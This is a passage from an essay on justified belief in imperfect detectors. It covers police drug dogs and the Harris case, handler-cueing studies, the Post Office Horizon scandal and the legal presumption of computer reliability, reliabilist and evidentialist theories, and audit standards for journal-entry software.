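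An evidentialist will like Kagan's refusal to judge by hindsight. Wheetley's evidence included the courses, the weekly exercises and Harris's nervousness, and it supported some confidence that a search would find something. If he remembered the searches that had found nothing, they were part of his evidence too, even if he hadn't recorded them, so a court that wants to know what his evidence supported should ask him about them. Failing to keep records was a failure to gather evidence, which Feldman and Conee regard as a fault in how someone inquires, not in how well their belief fits their evidence. An evidentialist can therefore accept that Wheetley's confidence suited the evidence he had and still think Florida's judges were right to want him to collect more.

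The courts disagreed about whether good results in training are enough evidence of a dog's accuracy on the road. That disagreement does not match the one between the schools. The Florida judges asked what an officer without records could have cause to think, which is an evidentialist's question, but they wanted records because those might show how accurate the dog really was. Kagan considered the officer's reasons too.

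### Why the Court distrusted field records

Kagan argued that field records contain errors in both directions. If a dog walks past a car full of drugs without alerting, the officer doesn't search the car and nobody learns of the miss. If a dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the drugs may have been too well hidden or too small in quantity to find, or the dog may have smelled traces of drugs that were no longer there. She considered controlled tests the better measure because the people who set them know where the drugs are.

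Kagan was right that a controlled test can provide something that field records can't, since validation requires cases whose true state is known independently. But her objections weaken the case for field records less than she supposed. Missed drugs affect the hit rate, but a judge who is asked to approve a search needs to know how strongly an alert indicates drugs, and the share of past alerts that led to drugs is directly relevant to that. Old smells matter for the same reason, because a dog that alerts to them may be detecting odours correctly but is a poor guide to which cars are worth searching. Kagan answered that a well-trained dog's alert still makes it fairly probable that the officer will find drugs or other evidence of a drug crime. How probable depends on how often the smell outlasts the drugs, and field records would help to show that.

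A measure also doesn't have to be free of error to be useful. Suppose that, because of old smells and good hiding places, officers find drugs after only 40% of a good dog's alerts and 10% of a bad dog's. If a particular dog's last 20 alerts led to two finds, that record is about 92 times as probable for a bad dog as for a good one. This calculation requires a rough estimate of how often a good dog's alerts lead to finds in similar work. Without one, a handler can blame every empty car on an old smell, so roadside results can never show that the dog is unreliable.

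Kagan also argued that police forces have a strong incentive to use good training and certification, because inaccurate dogs waste their time and expose them to needless risk. That is true of a force that aims to find drugs efficiently, but an individual officer who already wants to search a car has some incentive to prefer a dog that alerts readily. In *Cueing and Probable Cause* (2011), Ensminger and Papet defend the use of dogs but warn handlers against treating an alert as an easy way to justify searching on a hunch.

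### What handlers expect

The best-known evidence for that worry comes from *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* by Lisa Lit and colleagues (2011). In their experiment, eighteen dogs trained to find drugs, explosives or both searched four rooms of a church twice with their handlers. None of the rooms contained drugs or explosives, so every alert was false. The experimenters told handlers that each room might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper marked the location of a scent in two of the rooms (UC Davis Health, 2011). One marked room and one unmarked room also contained sausages and tennis balls as decoys to attract the dogs.

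In 144 searches the handlers reported 225 alerts. The rooms did not differ in their average number of alerts, but searches without any alert were more common in rooms without red paper. Where there was paper, alerts clustered at the marked spot. The paper attracted more alerts than the sausages and tennis balls did, even though only the handlers could understand what it was supposed to mean.

The experiment shows that expectations can determine where a handler reports an alert. It doesn't show how accurate the teams are in ordinary work, because there was nothing to find and therefore no hit rate to measure. Lit said that the results do not detract from the teams' ability to perform successfully. The handlers also had some expectation of scents in the unmarked rooms, because they had heard that there might be scents in all the rooms. An observer noted the alerts that handlers reported, but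 nobody filmed the dogs. It is therefore unclear whether the dogs picked up unconscious cues, as the horse Clever Hans did when he appeared to do arithmetic, or whether the handlers saw alerts that were not there.

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, tried conditions closer to normal work. Twenty professional teams and 39 amateur ones searched three areas, with a target scent in each of the first two and none in the last. Half the handlers knew that there were exactly two scents and that one area was empty, and the other half did not. This made no difference to the number of false alerts. However, the two groups later reported similar expectations of finding a scent in the last area. The information may not have changed what the handlers expected, and if so, the result is no evidence that expectations are harmless.

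The same experiment gives rough estimates of both the hit rate and the false-alert rate. Of the 20 professional teams, 50% found the scent in the first area, 65% found it in the second, and 40% gave a false alert in the empty one. Some also gave false alerts in the areas that had a scent. Depending on how many of those teams also found the scent there, an alert somewhere in an area had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 to 1.8, which would be far too weak to support a search by itself. But only eight teams gave a false alert in the empty area, several of the dogs searched for things other than drugs, and the empty area always came last, after the two with a scent.

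Even a small effect of a handler's expectations on his dog matters when an officer combines his reasons for suspicion. Ensminger and Papet point out that if a handler passes a hunch on to his dog, the alert does not independently support the hunch. Suppose 5% of stopped cars contain drugs and a driver's nervousness triples the odds, raising the probability to about 14%. An independent alert with a likelihood ratio of 9.5 would raise it to 60%. If the dog alerts only because the driver's nervousness made the handler suspicious, the probability stays at 14%, although the officer appears to have two reasons for suspicion.

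A handler who merely suspects that drugs are in a place can prompt a dog to alert there, and will sometimes be right. Ensminger and Papet criticise an Iowa court for overlooking this when it reasoned that a handler could not have prompted a dog to alert at the right place unless he already knew that drugs were there. They also describe a 2009 case in which an Arizona trial court excluded the evidence because the dog had alerted at empty vehicles during certification, where old smells could not explain the alerts. They nevertheless reject the conclusion that Lit's experiment discredits alerts in general, and recommend that training always include empty places.

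### Controlled searches and street searches

Ensminger and Papet also co-wrote a larger study with Jezierski and other colleagues, published in 2014. It covered 164 Polish police dogs and 1,219 searches for hidden drugs in the places where the police normally trained and tested the dogs. The dogs indicated the right spot in 87.7% of cases and a wrong one in 5.3%, and in the remaining 7% they found nothing within ten minutes. They were correct in 83.2% of room searches, 63.5% of searches outside cars and 57.9% of searches inside cars. In police examinations they gave more false alerts and fewer correct ones than at the end of training. The smell of a drug could persist for at least 48 hours, which makes Wheetley's explanation of the door handle plausible.

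The 5.3% seems to be how often dogs chose the wrong spot when a drug was present, not how often they would falsely alert at a clean car. The three overall figures add up to 100%, which suggests that there was a drug to find in every search they cover. In *Efficacy of drug detection by fully-trained police dogs varies by breed*, the National Canine Research Council criticises the study's comparison of breeds because other differences between the dogs might explain the results.

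Field figures look much worse. In New South Wales, Australia, police dogs with six weeks of initial training and new tests every three months sniffed people at stations, nightclubs and concerts. In the first nine months of 2011, their alerts led to 14,102 searches, and the police found drugs in 2,854 of them, or about 20%. The share of searches that found nothing, about 80%, depends on how many people carried drugs as well as on the dogs, though supporters of Harris described it as a false-alert rate. The alerts had a likelihood ratio of about 12 if 2% of the people sniffed carried drugs, but only about 2.3 if 10% did.

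Prosecutors replied that many of those people might have been near drugs earlier. This could account for much of the 80%, but it doesn't as easily explain why the share of successful alerts ranged from 7% for one dog to 56% for another. Some dogs may have worked in places with more drug users. But if the dogs did similar work, old smells should have affected them about equally, and such a large difference suggests that some dogs were much more accurate than others.

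Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested whether certification predicts performance by putting 56 working explosives-dog teams through a demanding national certification test and a set of more realistic searches. To pass the test, a team had to find at least 90% of the explosives with a false-alert rate below 10%. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day passed; the best found 88% with a false-alert rate of 6%. Teams that did well on the test mostly did well in the realistic searches, which supports Kagan's trust in tests. But the experimenters had planted the explosives in the realistic searches too, and the evaluators knew where they were. The results show that a dog can be in regular service without meeting a strict standard, so a court that presumes a certified dog to be reliable needs to know what the certificate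 required.

### One alert, many processes

These figures illustrate the generality problem, which is how to describe the process behind a belief. Only a type of process can be reliable, since a single event produces either a true belief or a false one, and every event belongs to many types. Beddor believes there is a dog outside because he sees it, and he asks why we should describe the process as vision when it was also vision of a dog, or vision in good light on a Tuesday afternoon. Similarly, when Wheetley inferred from Aldo's alert that there were drugs in the truck, he was trusting a police dog, a police dog at the roadside, Aldo, and Aldo at the truck of a nervous man. Some of these types have very different success rates, as far as anyone has measured them.

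| Type of process | Nearest available figure |
|---|---|
| Trusting a police dog in a room | Correct in 83% of Polish searches |
| Trusting a police dog outside a car | Correct in 64% of Polish searches |
| Trusting a police dog's alert to a passer-by | Drugs found after 20% of alerts in New South Wales |
| Trusting the most and least successful dogs there | Drugs found after 56% and 7% of alerts |
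| Trusting Aldo in training | All hidden drugs found, false alarms not counted |
| Trusting Aldo at Harris's truck | None of his five drugs found after two alerts |

The figures measure different things, so one can't rank the types directly by them. But a reliabilist who requires a process to produce true beliefs well over half the time could call Wheetley's belief justified on some of these descriptions and unjustified on others. Describing the process more narrowly doesn't solve the problem. The narrowest description, trusting Aldo at that truck on that day, covers only one belief, which was false. If every process were described this narrowly, a belief would be justified exactly when it was true.

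The gap between the training yard and the roadside has two causes. One is that dogs may perform differently in the two places. Karpinsky and colleagues found that teams in one trial located a certain explosive only 5% of the time on the first day, when it was in a box closed with tape, and 67% of the time on the second. Many handlers said they did not normally train with closed boxes. Changing the handler can also affect performance. *You Are Not My Handler!* reports that nine dogs found significantly fewer targets with a second handler, and that three of them did not work for that handler at all. A handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* contrasted a dog with a gun, which fires the same way whoever holds it. Aldo's 120-hour course with another handler is therefore weaker evidence about his work with Wheetley than their later training together.

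The other cause is the difference in base rates, which would remain even if Aldo performed identically everywhere. Wheetley testified that he might hide drugs in six to eight out of ten vehicles in training. If a dog with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10% trains with drugs in seven out of ten vehicles, about 96% of its alerts will be correct. On a road where 5% of vehicles contain drugs, about 33% of the same dog's alerts will be correct. Believing every alert is therefore a reliable habit in the training yard but not on the road.

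Some reliabilist proposals narrow the choice. Lyons takes the process to be whatever mental procedure Wheetley followed, so if he reacted to Aldo's alerts in the same way everywhere, yard and roadside fall under one type. A reliabilist must then decide which situations to count when measuring how often that procedure leads to the truth. Beddor mentions counting situations close to the believer's own or conditions that are normal for the process. Wheetley was at the roadside, and police dogs normally work there, so both options favour roadside figures over training logs. Neither settles whether to count all roads and all drivers or only nervous drivers in Liberty County.

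The courts faced a similar choice. Kagan in effect assessed Wheetley as someone who trusted a dog with good results in controlled tests, while the Florida judges saw him as trusting this dog, with this handler, on the road. Evidentialists face the choice too. They can tell Wheetley to consider all his evidence, but if he knows that dogs do well in tests and that most street searches find nothing, he still has to decide how much each fact bears on the truck in front of him.

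### A dog that nobody tested

The case of John Preston, a former Pennsylvania state trooper, shows what can happen when courts neither demand tests nor check certificates. In the early 1980s he testified for prosecutors across the United States about Harass II, his tracking dog, which did not search for drugs. He claimed that the dog could follow a person's scent months or years later, along busy streets and even after a hurricane. Tracking experts say this is impossible. He also testified falsely at least twice about his certification. Prosecutors used the dog's signals to help prove guilt, which requires far more than a fair probability. DNA evidence freed at least two of the men he helped convict, each after more than twenty years in prison.

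In 1983 federal postal investigators alleged that Preston asked the investigators on his cases what result they wanted and led the dog to it. If so, the dog's signals added nothing to what those investigators already believed. In 1984 Gilbert Goshorn, a judge in Brevard County, Florida, tested the dog on a trail that was shorter, fresher and simpler than those in Preston's cases, and the dog failed to follow it. Goshorn offered another attempt the next day, but Preston left town.

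## The Post Office's auditors and the Horizon accounting system

Judge Goshorn discredited Preston's dog with one short trail, but people whom the British Post Office prosecuted using figures from its accounting system, Horizon, had no comparable way to test the system. Payne's *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (2025) reports that, according to the first volume of a public inquiry's report, faulty software led to the wrongful conviction of about 1,000 people across the UK between 1999 and 2015. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

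Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office insisted for years that it was reliable. This is the reverse of Norman's case, in which his clairvoyance was accurate but he had no evidence that it was. The Horizon case therefore helps to show whether reliability is necessary for justification, which Norman's case leaves open.

### How a branch came up short

Many of the defendants were sub-postmasters, who run branch post offices, often inside a shop that they also own. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021) describes Horizon, the system they had to use. The computer company ICL, which Fujitsu later took over, designed Horizon and installed it in branches in 2000. An online version replaced the original in 2010. Horizon recorded every transaction and used these records to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster declared the cash every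 day and completed a statement of accounts at the end of each trading period, which lasted a week at first and later four or five weeks. If the branch held less than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall.

A shortfall was in effect an alarm for missing money. It was a false alarm if a bug had made Horizon's figure too high and no cash was missing.

To find a shortfall, a visiting Post Office auditor had to compare what was in the branch with Horizon's figure. Counting the cash could show that money the sub-postmaster had declared was not there, but it could not show whether Horizon's figure was correct, because the auditor took that figure from the system itself.

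### From a shortfall to a debt or a prosecution

Horizon gave sub-postmasters no means of disputing its figures, so they had to telephone a helpline. At the end of the trading period they had to make up any shortfall with their own money or through deductions from their future income. Even when they had challenged a shortfall through the helpline, the Post Office treated it as an undisputed debt and offered at most a year to pay. It expected sub-postmasters to prove that a loss was not their responsibility. Mr Justice Fraser, who tried civil claims by about 580 of them in 2019, found that the Post Office had overstated what they owed under their contracts. He called its threatening letters to one claimant "oppressive behaviour". The claimants put their losses at about £18 million, an average of some £31,000 each.

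One of them was Mrs Stubbs, whose case Fraser described in an earlier judgment in the *Post Office Group Litigation*. She had helped run her branch for over two decades, at first while her husband was alive, and had a good record. When shortfalls appeared, there were many attempts to find the cause, and some Post Office staff tried to get an explanation from Fujitsu. None of those staff gave evidence at the trial, so the judge couldn't tell how many similar cases they knew of or whether they had considered her record. That record was evidence against theft and even habitual carelessness, but it could not show what had caused the shortfalls.

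For other sub-postmasters, an auditor's visit led to a criminal charge. Until about 2015, the Post Office itself prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Some had hidden a shortfall by declaring cash they didn't have, because they couldn't explain the loss or afford to repay it. An auditor who discovered such a false declaration had found real dishonesty, but only weak evidence of theft. Suppose 90% of thieves would hide a shortfall this way, and so would 60% of innocent people told to repay money they didn't have. The false declaration then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of theft, so an auditor who had thought theft 50% likely should now think it 60% likely.

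### How faulty Horizon was

In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), the High Court judge, Fraser, found that Horizon had 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and that there was evidence 22 of them had caused lasting effects. He described the original version of Horizon as "not remotely robust" and the online version as only slightly better. Fujitsu could insert or change transactions without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction would look like the sub-postmaster's own.

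One witness, Mr Latif, had trained other sub-postmasters for the Post Office. He testified that he followed the routine steps for moving £2,000 from one terminal to another, and that the money vanished from the system. A Post Office witness said this could not have happened. Fraser believed Mr Latif and compared the Post Office's attitude to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

Fraser found a "material risk" that Horizon had caused shortfalls, but that doesn't establish that it caused most of them. Still, even if a system gets nearly every account right, many of the shortfalls it reports can be false. Suppose that 10,000 branches balance their accounts in a month and that cash is really missing from 20 of them. If Horizon shows a shortfall at all 20, and a bug creates a false shortfall at 1 in 500 of the other branches, there will be about 40 shortfalls, half of them false. Horizon will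 have been right about 99.8% of the accounts. So someone who knows only that Horizon is nearly always right doesn't know how far to trust a shortfall it reports.

### A record that could only favour Horizon

In August 2010 Rod Ismay, the Post Office's head of product and branch accounting, wrote a report defending Horizon. It cited the record of prosecutions as evidence that the sub-postmasters were guilty and the system was sound. This resembles Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge, because a conviction that depended on Horizon's figures could not independently confirm them.

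Repayments were no better as evidence. A sub-postmaster who borrowed money to clear a false shortfall left much the same trace in the accounts as one who returned money he had taken. If every shortfall ends in a repayment, a dismissal or a conviction, whatever its cause, the record of outcomes looks the same whether the system is good or bad, so the record's likelihood ratio is 1.

In his report, Ismay also considered an independent review, to give others the confidence the Post Office already had. He warned that the Post Office would have to disclose any review in court, and that any sign of doubt about its own systems would mean halting all its prosecutions. But a review could have supported Horizon only if it could also have gone against it. In July 2012, the Post Office appointed an outside firm, Second Sight, to carry out a review. The firm concluded that in some circumstances Horizon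 could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view.

### The presumption that the computer was right

A defendant who blamed Horizon also had to overcome a rule of English law. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a statement produced by a computer as evidence of a fact only if somebody showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy.

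In 1997 the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms in England and Wales, proposed repealing section 69 without a replacement. Parliament repealed it in a 1999 Act. From 2000, the year Horizon reached the branches, courts instead presumed that a computer had been operating correctly at the relevant time. The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show that it is not.

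If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working properly, the party relying on it has to prove that it was. This was hard to show in the Horizon cases because the evidence of faults was in Fujitsu's internal records. The Post Office had a contractual right to see them, yet the Court of Appeal knew of no case among the 42 before it in which the defence had received Fujitsu's records of bugs. Unlike the presumption for certified dogs, the presumption for computers applies even if nobody has tested them.

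The presumption is also better suited to breakdowns, which users often notice, than to bugs, which can produce a wrong figure that looks like any other. Horizon did not alert sub-postmasters to its bugs.

Keeping section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. It would have made the Post Office produce evidence that Horizon was working properly, but a confident or dishonest manager could have supplied that. National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports the government's similar view that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court about a computer's accuracy, though it might help defendants question the evidence against them.

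In January 2025 the government opened a consultation on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose, without committing itself to a replacement. The consultation closed on 15 April 2025. The government suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including evidence from accounting programs such as Horizon and automated fraud detection. The reform would exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs, and the government put breathalyser readouts in this category too. A breathalyser is a detector in the same sense as a drug dog, so this limit would leave some detectors under the old presumption.

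Probable Futures, in a submission to the consultation, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated. It noted that parts of the criminal justice system now use probabilistic models, including AI systems, whose outputs are uncertain. Showing that such a model was "operating correctly" may not establish that its outputs are reliable, because a model that works as its makers intended may still have a high false-alarm rate.

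### Renée and the demon

Whether an auditor could justifiably believe a faulty system is a practical version of what philosophers call the new evil demon problem, which comes from an example Stewart Cohen used against reliabilism in 1984. In Beddor's version, Renée's life seems ordinary, but a demon causes all her perceptual experiences in order to deceive her. When she seems to pick up her morning coffee, there is no cup. Perception is thoroughly unreliable in her world, yet many people think she is justified in believing that the cup is there. If they are right, a belief can be justified without coming from a reliable process.

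Everything seems to Renée just as it would to somebody drinking real coffee. Internalists argue that if the two are equally justified, that suggests justification in general depends only on what is accessible to the believer.

An auditor who trusted Horizon differs from Renée in two ways. Renée cannot discover the deception from her experiences, but the Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for its records. Some of the shortfalls Horizon reported may also have been genuine, whereas Renée's perception always misleads her. If most shortfalls were genuine, even a simple reliabilist can say that an auditor who believed in a false one was justified, because a reliable process sometimes produces a false belief. Horizon is a counterexample to reliabilism only if false shortfalls were common and the auditor's belief was still justified.

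### Blameless but unjustified

Some philosophers say that Renée is not justified in her beliefs, only blameless for holding them. Beddor illustrates the difference with a driver whose speedometer has just stopped working properly. The limit is 60 miles per hour, the dial shows 59 and the car is doing 61. The driver is speeding, but he has a good excuse because he had no reason to suspect the speedometer. Similarly, an auditor who had heard only praise for Horizon might have broken a rule against believing unreliable sources but have a good excuse.

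Beddor has two doubts about this reply. Renée seems to believe what she should, since it would be odd to tell her to deny that the cup is there or to suspend judgment. The reply also implies that people who call her justified are confusing justification with blamelessness, and he questions whether there is independent reason to think people confuse the two.

The first doubt is weaker for an auditor. Renée could hardly eat breakfast without beliefs about cups, but an auditor could report Horizon's figure and her own count without deciding whether any money had gone missing. Auditors could normally suspend judgment in their work, so it isn't odd to say that she should have done so.

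Lyons suggests that the beliefs Renée infers from other beliefs may have a different merit, which is that they come from a conditionally reliable process, even if her starting beliefs are false. The auditor's subtraction was such a process, because it would have given her the correct shortfall if the figure for what the branch should hold had been correct. Beddor objects that someone who believes that the moon is made of cheese and that techno is the highest form of art can combine the two beliefs by equally sound logic and still reach an absurd conclusion. Correct subtraction likewise does little to support an accusation if the starting figure is wrong.

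### Reliable in normal conditions

Other reliabilists change where a process has to be reliable so that Renée's beliefs count as justified. Attributor reliabilism requires the process to be reliable in the world of the person judging the belief. People who call Renée justified live in a world where perception works, so they are right. The theory also implies that the demon could truly say, from his own world, that she is not justified. Attributor reliabilism doesn't help justify the auditor's belief, because she and everyone who judges her live in the world where Horizon had bugs.

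Goldman proposed in 1986 that justification depends on reliability in normal worlds, meaning worlds that fit our general beliefs about what the world is like. Perception is reliable in those worlds, and accounting software presumably is too, if people generally believe that computers calculate correctly. John Pollock and Joe Cruz objected that these general beliefs may themselves be unjustified and, if so, they shouldn't determine which other beliefs are justified. English courts had turned a general belief about computers into a presumption. The objection matters for Horizon because, on Goldman's proposal, public faith in computers could have helped to justify belief in false shortfalls that the software produced.

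Later versions define normal conditions as those in which a process can fulfil its function. The demon prevents Renée's sight from fulfilling its function. One influential account explains functions by their history. On this account, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts exist. Beddor notes that this account gives the wrong result if Renée's ancestors always lived under the demon. Their sight never represented the world accurately, so the account implies that hers does not have the function of doing so.

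A device can instead get its function from its designers' intentions, and Horizon's designers presumably meant it to calculate correctly what a branch should hold. But Horizon's bugs were part of the system itself, whereas Renée's eyes may be good even when her surroundings are abnormal. If normal conditions exclude bugs, almost any badly made detector is reliable in normal conditions, and its designers' good intentions replace validation. If normal conditions include the software as Fujitsu installed it, the auditor is no better off than under simple reliabilism.

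### Three people who trusted the figures

The theories differ most about an auditor who knew nothing of the bugs. The table shows whether the belief that cash was missing from a branch is justified under each theory. It assumes that false shortfalls were common enough to make trusting the shortfalls Horizon showed unreliable, and that nobody had checked the branch's detailed records.

| View | Early auditor with good reason to trust Horizon | Auditor who had heard many complaints | Manager who knew of serious bugs |
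|---|---|---|---|
| Evidentialism | Justified | Should probably suspend judgment | Unjustified |
| Simple reliabilism | Unjustified | Unjustified | Unjustified |
| Blameless but unjustified | Unjustified, with an excuse | Unjustified, with a weaker excuse | Unjustified, without an excuse |
| Reliability in bug-free conditions | Justified | Justified unless the complaints are a defeater | Unjustified because of a defeater |

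All these verdicts concern missing cash. Even the early auditor needed more evidence to believe there had been a theft, because miscounting or an assistant's mistake can also leave a branch short. The Post Office habitually attributed shortfalls to dishonesty, or at best carelessness, without that evidence.

An auditor's confidence in Horizon should depend partly on how many complaints she has heard. Suppose she starts out 95% confident that Horizon rarely creates false shortfalls. A single complaint is weak evidence against this, because thieves can blame the software too. Suppose half the people she confronts would blame Horizon if it worked well, and three quarters would if it often failed. Each complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a faulty system. One complaint raises her probability that Horizon is faulty from 5% to about 7%. Ten in a row, from people who haven't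 influenced one another, raise it to about 75%. If she instead disregards each complaint because a thief might say the same thing, her probability is still 5% after the tenth.

A single report from a witness with nothing to gain can be strong evidence of a fault. In 2001 Fujitsu recorded that Royal Mail engineers had visited a branch reporting "phantom" sales and had seen the phantom transactions themselves. If an engineer is fifty times as likely to report this when the system is faulty as when it is not, one such report raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 72%. Fujitsu nevertheless blamed operator error, a conclusion that Fraser called "simply and entirely unsupportable".

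A Post Office manager's assurance that Horizon was robust might have restored the justification of an auditor who had heard complaints, since one defeater can defeat another. It should have done so only if the manager was less likely to give the assurance when Horizon was faulty. If he would have given it in either case, it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and did nothing to offset the complaints. An auditor in 2001 could reasonably expect her employer to admit a serious fault, but she had less reason to expect this if she had watched it reject complaint after complaint without investigating.

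Some managers had much better evidence. A note from 2010, which Post Office and Fujitsu staff considered at a meeting, described a bug then affecting about 40 branches. The bug could make a branch's accounts appear to balance when the branch really had a loss or a gain. The note warned that the bug, if widely known, might reduce branches' confidence in Horizon and affect legal cases in which they were disputing its data. It listed three possible solutions and their risks: changing the branches' figures might raise questions about "tampering", correcting the accounts through the usual refund process might reveal that Horizon could lose data, and writing off the losses would be unfair to branches owed money.

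A manager who knew this had an undercutting defeater for the belief that a disputed shortfall was real. One bug in 40 branches makes "Horizon cannot be wrong" an unacceptable reason for believing in any shortfall, though it doesn't make every shortfall equally doubtful. For an evidentialist, the defeater remains part of the manager's evidence even if he ignores it. For Goldman, a manager who could easily have recalled the bug and worked out what it implied failed to use a reliable process available to him.

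Williams has concluded that a number of senior and less senior employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. The remaining five volumes of his report will cover the system's history from its beginnings. Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* on 8 July 2026 that these volumes were still some months from being ready, partly because he must first give the people he criticises a chance to respond.

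### What the auditors were not told

If an auditor didn't know about the 2010 note, however, it wasn't part of her evidence, so for evidentialists it didn't affect whether her belief was justified. Goldman's condition about available processes gives the same result, since she couldn't have discovered the note by reflection. Both accounts imply that if her belief was otherwise justified, it remained so because the Post Office hid information that would have defeated it.

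One could avoid this result by saying that evidence a person had a duty to gather counts against a belief even if they never gathered it. Feldman and Conee would reject this, as they did in the case of the physicist who failed to hear an objection. It is also often hard to know what the missing evidence would have shown, since a proper inquiry into some shortfalls might have proved that the cash was missing. It seems better to say that an auditor who failed to inquire was wrong to make an accusation, whether or not her belief was justified.

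In many cases the obvious check was to consult Fujitsu's audit data, which recorded every keystroke at the branch and so allowed each transaction to be traced. The Post Office generally relied on less detailed management data, which was quicker and cheaper to obtain. Fraser accepted that the Post Office need not consult the audit data for every correction, but he could think of no sensible reason not to do so in a dispute.

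The rule for deciding when an inquiry is worth its cost supports him. Suppose that obtaining and studying the data costs £500 and would settle whether a £20,000 shortfall is real, and that a mistaken demand would do £20,000 of harm. The inquiry is then worthwhile whenever the probability of a false shortfall is above 2.5%. Even an auditor who was justifiably 95% confident that the money was missing should therefore have asked for the data. The threshold is lower if the mistake could send somebody to prison.

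In July 2013 a sub-postmaster reported that Horizon had added a phantom cheque to his accounts. A senior Post Office official told a colleague that the claim needed more details and Fujitsu's involvement, adding that "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things". Fraser thought this reply showed complacency bordering on fear of what an investigation might find. The sub-postmaster's report gave the official a reason to investigate, even though he had no proof that a bug had produced the cheque and may not even have had enough evidence to believe it.

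The law placed such duties on the Post Office as a prosecutor. The code of practice for criminal investigations requires investigators to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry. Prosecutors have a separate duty to disclose material that might undermine their case or help the defence. In effect, this duty entitles the accused to defeaters that the prosecution would prefer to ignore. It also makes it less important to settle what each auditor believed, because the organisation bringing the case has to search its own records.

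Disclosure was especially important because each side lacked some of the other's evidence. An innocent sub-postmaster knew that she had not taken the money, but an auditor had no direct way of knowing this. She could not expect a court to take her word for it, and to rebut the presumption she needed evidence about Horizon that only the Post Office and Fujitsu could provide. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal (2021) quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it, on the ground that the prosecutions had been an abuse of process, and rejected the other three appeals. Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office* called the extent of the disclosure failings "remarkable and very concerning".

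## Financial auditors and certified software

The Post Office's auditors relied on Horizon for the figure they needed to check. Financial auditors, who give an opinion on a company's annual accounts, have to ask whether they can rely on the company's records. Many now search those records with their own software, so they depend on both the company's system and their own. The largest audit firms certify such software before their staff use it. Unlike the charity's auditor, an auditor at one of these firms therefore has assurance from someone who has tested the program.

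### How software picks out a journal entry

A journal entry records a transaction or an adjustment in a company's ledger. A manager who wants to exaggerate profits can make a false one, for example by recording a sale that never happened. Auditing standards therefore require auditors to test journal entries, but a large company may make millions of them a year.

The simplest programs apply rules that the auditor chooses, such as flagging every sale above a certain amount, every entry by a certain person, or every invoice whose date doesn't match the shipping date. Others use machine learning to find which accounts, amounts, people and times usually go together, and flag the entries that fit the pattern worst.

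The program detects unusual entries, but auditors treat such a flag as an alarm for a false one. A company that buys a new headquarters will make an honest entry unlike any other in its ledger. If a manager invents a sale of ordinary size every Friday, the false entries will look normal, and a program that learns from this ledger will treat them as part of the pattern.

Suppose a ledger has 200,000 entries, of which 20 are false, and the program flags 14 of the false entries and 1,000 of the honest ones. The program's likelihood ratio is about 140, far better than that of any detector discussed so far, yet only about 1.4% of the flagged entries are false. The auditor has to investigate the flagged entries by checking contracts, delivery notes and bank statements and asking staff for explanations.

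Even if she identifies all 14 false entries among the flagged entries, she won't know how many the program missed. If its hit rate is 70%, there were 20 false entries and 6 remain. If its hit rate is 14%, there were 100 and 86 remain. If each false entry overstates profits by £20,000, the remaining error is £120,000 in the first case and £1.72 million in the second. Checking 100 unflagged entries at random would have only about a 4% chance of finding any of the 86. The false-alarm rate determines how much of her time the program wastes, but the hit rate matters more for her opinion because it also covers the entries the program did not flag.

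### What auditors have to be sure of

Auditors aim for reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to influence the people who use the accounts. US and international standards both describe this assurance as high but not absolute, and neither gives a numerical threshold. An auditor can have reasonable assurance while still unsure about some small entries, and can lack it even when every flag her software raised was correct, if she doesn't know what the software missed.

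The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. In the US, these requirements are in AS 1105, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Under the standard, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if the company has effective controls over the information.

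The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) adapted this standard to the growing use of software. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, which means from 2026 for companies that report by calendar year. When auditors use information that the company produced, they must test its accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. A new paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information, such as purchase orders and shipping documents, that the company received from others and passed on to its auditors. The auditors must find out where this information came from and how the company handled it. They must also test either whether the company altered it or the company's controls.

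The second of these rules was unpopular with audit firms. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents them, asked for a delay because it found paragraph .10A too unclear to apply (*Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*, 2025). The PCAOB (2025) issued a statement about the paragraph that September but kept the amendments' effective date.

ISA 500, the corresponding international standard, likewise requires auditors to consider whether information is relevant and reliable before they use it as evidence. When the company supplies the information, they must, where necessary, get evidence that it is accurate and complete, and they must judge whether it is precise and detailed enough.

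All these rules would have helped the Post Office's auditors, because they concern the data that go into an analysis. They don't tell an auditor how accurate her own software has to be. The PCAOB expressly left the suitability of tools to the rules on firms' quality control, and international standard-setters do the same. An auditor can therefore take a ledger that has passed every test of reliability and run it through a program whose hit rate nobody knows.

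### When a flag counts as evidence

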